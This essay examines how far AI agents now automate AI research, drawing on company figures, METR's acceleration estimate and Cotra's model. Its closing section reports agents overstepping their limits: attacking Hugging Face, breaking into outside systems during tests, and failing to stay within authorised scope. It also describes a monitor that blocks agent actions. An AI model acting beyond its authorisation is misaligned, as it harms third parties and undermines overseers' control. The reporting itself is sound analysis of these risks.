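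This looks more like a missing skill than a list of rare cases, and AI systems can gain a missing skill quickly. Go programs were weak for decades partly because nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo learned to judge this through self-play, but each of those games had a clear winner. In a research project, it may take months to find out whether a decision was right.

AI reviewers might supply a faster signal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their agents' review tool correctly rejected every draft, and that training could use a reliable reviewer. But both papers were bad, so a tool that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

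### Would newer models do better?

Newer models may already have some of the missing judgment. Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in trial runs without extended reasoning, so the results do depend on the model's abilities. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to test more papers with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of their study since July 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Nadgir's or Chen's study either.

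The nearest later evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, which asks agents to write a follow-up to a recent scientific paper. The original paper's author supplied the direction, so that a weak result would reflect the agent's work and not a poor idea. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same test, describes agents that chose their own direction, so it is unclear how much freedom they had. Nine agents made 135 submissions. Only 21 passed the checks on research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the recorded outputs, and none of those 21 also met the standards for completeness and scientific quality.

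Those standards are strict, because failing one criterion fails a whole category. The judge was another AI model, GPT-6 Astra. The test covers the computational and physical sciences, so it can't replace a repeat of the shadow evaluations, but it suggests that the careful honesty of Kirgis's two agents may not be typical. METR's November results on work that calls for judgment also show no sign that the weakness has gone.

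## What the AI laboratories report about their own work

Good results on prepared tasks may not carry over to real AI development. The most direct evidence of whether they do comes from the records of the companies that develop AI. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up of its small training script as a real-world training speed-up.

The companies decide what to publish, and most of their figures measure how much of the work AI does rather than how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

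### What researchers expected in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations. All eight expected engineering, mainly coding and debugging, to drive the automation of AI R&D over the next five years. One reason may be that, as they described their work, coming up with a hypothesis was essential but fairly quick, while implementing it took much longer, even for senior people.

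The eight researchers disagreed about how quickly AI would automate their work. Two thought that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only a modest effect, and the other four were in between. One researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

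Owen also showed them two sample tasks from tests then in development. In one, an agent had to replace a model's attention calculation with one that needs less computation, retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it had to find a timing fault in code running on an AI chip. Six of the eight thought that an agent able to do such tasks would automate a significant part of AI R&D, but six also doubted that AI would get that far soon. One of the sceptics pointed out that the hardest faults to find produce wrong results without any error message.

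Eight people are a small sample, but two years later the doubters look too cautious. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

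A concern about reliability has held up better. One researcher asked how to interpret an agent's report that a new method failed, since the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake.

### Most of the code and a quarter of the research

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. That figure was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

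The 80% figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative, because its tracing misses some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other programs rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar claim in 2025, but in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs*, Redwood Research doubted that it was true at the time.

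Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may well be useful, but they didn't shorten the development of the next model by four years.

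A second figure comes closer to measuring whether agents can replace people. Anthropic rates its R&D work on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

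None of the work Anthropic rated had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, that level would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic based its ratings on internal Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

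Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without correction from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, still short of the first nine (90%). The failure rate fell from 74% to 24%, or about threefold. At that rate a tenfold fall would take about a year, faster than the two years Karpathy estimated for Tesla but slower than a games-like trajectory would require. The comparison is rough because staff choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed.

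### Carry-over to judgment and to larger models

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make the small choices of direction that researchers make every day. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. A model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. It judged the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview.

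The researcher had chosen badly in these cases, and Claude could often improve on the choice. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents looked for ways to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

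### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it reports "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

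Help Net Security reported in September that a person had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The success rate therefore measures what agents and people achieve together. Karpathy expected hidden human help of this kind, based on his experience with self-driving, but OpenAI disclosed it.

OpenAI's records also suggest slower progress than the tests do. In September, Naam read them as showing that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In his later essay, he finds that the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. A four-month doubling time would have doubled the horizon over that period.

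Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than the tests. Alternatively, staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. A request that takes a person 15 minutes in October may then be harder for an agent than a 15-minute request in January, and the measured horizon would stay flat even if the agents had improved. OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same requests to distinguish between the two explanations.

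### How most of the code can mean only a third more speed

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up a research team. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time, and AI starts writing 80% of the lines. These are the routine lines, which used to take only half of the coding time. If the other lines and all other work take as long as before, the team saves a quarter of its total time and works 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as fast.

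If the 26% figure were a share of working time, and the work that Claude leads took people no time, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the work in which Claude only assists.

Thomas Kwa of METR, writing for himself and not for METR on LessWrong, considers what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies. He points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. By the formula used earlier for research projects, people who spent half their time coding could at most double their results and the accompanying code, even if coding became instant.

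Faster coding alone could raise code output eightfold only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of everyone's time. Otherwise, AI must have sped up the other work too, or each result must now use more code. Both probably happened at Anthropic. If engineers test many more ideas but find about as many good ones each month as before, code output rises without research going any faster.

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which says that its people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude also reviews every proposed change. A retrospective analysis found that such reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, so people still need to review code too. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

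Computing power also limits progress. An agent can write ten experiments in the time a person needs for one, but the experiments all have to share the same chips. Faster kernels help, though speeding one up with AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data about models, computing and staff to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving overall. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

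METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

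Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

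METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because growth in compute had not sped up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI helping people, not from AI working alone.

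The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

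Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

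The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included three newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Whether the true figure is just below or just above 2 matters mainly because of a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk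 Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

For the comparison with driving, the difference between 1.7 and 2 matters less than the fact that progress has sped up at all while people still direct the work. A self-driving car that needs a driver saves no labour, but Anthropic seems to have gained a good deal from agents that still need supervision. No one would have expected that from the driving comparison alone.

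### How much faster people would have to work

If METR is right, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

A model gets better through more training computing and through better methods, which produce the same results with less computing. The two multiply, so their growth rates add. Let *a* be the normal growth rate from better methods and *c* the normal rate from more computing. If only methods speed up, by a factor *x*, overall progress doubles when

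*ax* + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), or *x* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

Methods must improve three times as fast if methods and computing normally contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if methods normally contribute twice as much as computing. These are the two ends of Cotra's range.

Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling that rate without adding computing for experiments requires nine times as much work from the same people. The table applies both steps, assuming that methods and training computing normally contribute equally.

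| Researchers' work speeds up by | Better methods arrive faster by | Overall progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 25 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed today is about ten times, because the easiest discoveries come first and faster research uses them up sooner. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain in their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

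The agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging one's own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised output fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

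Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If researchers' work mattered more than computing, so that the rate of discovery grew with the 0.8 power of work, tripling that rate would take a fourfold speed-up in work instead of a ninefold one. Anthropic could then have doubled its pace with help that is useful but not extraordinary.

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Better models speed up researchers, who then build the next model sooner. The forecasts have been too low so far. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

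Her argument also contains the best reason for doubt. If discoveries keep getting harder, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to hold progress at twice its old rate. Progress speeds up further only if the help each new model adds outweighs the growing difficulty, and a single year of faster growth can't show which effect is stronger. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident about this.

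Better data from the companies would help answer the question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that they track how researchers divide their time and how much R&D spending goes on computing and equipment instead of people. In November OpenAI published a simpler measure, the perplexity of its models over time, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on other companies to do the same.

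### Pauses after agents exceeded their limits

Serious failures have slowed AI development in 2026, as they slowed self-driving. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI says that the pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

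OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent exceeded its authorised limits during training. This time it paused training and tool use more broadly for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

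These decisions resemble the history of Waymo's freeway service, which the company has suspended twice. In both fields, a system that did most of its work well was still not reliable enough for its operators to let it run unsupervised. The shelved release is the closest parallel, because OpenAI had a finished product and decided not to sell it.

But the failures differ in kind. Waymo's cars could not handle construction zones, which engineers can hope to fix by making them better drivers. The agents were skilled enough to do things that nobody had authorised. More skill alone won't solve this problem and may make it worse, so the trends in task length and success rates are of little use for predicting when it will improve.

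Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how often agents need stopping. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and a program checked their actions before they took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000 in all, which is about 0.7 for every agent running that month. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the program may have missed others. People reviewed only about 50 of the most serious cases a week, which means that far fewer agents than cars get a person's attention.

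The pauses have also been short compared with those in self-driving. Most lasted weeks. By late November, about two months after announcing its broadest halt, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Some of the new model's training may have predated the halt, so the release date doesn't show exactly when work resumed, but the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra did not delay its successor for long.

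Anthropic made fast progress during the months of the pauses. The three unreleased models that raised METR's estimate finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The companies had imposed the pauses themselves and could end them when they chose, whereas Waymo needs California's permission to return to the freeway.
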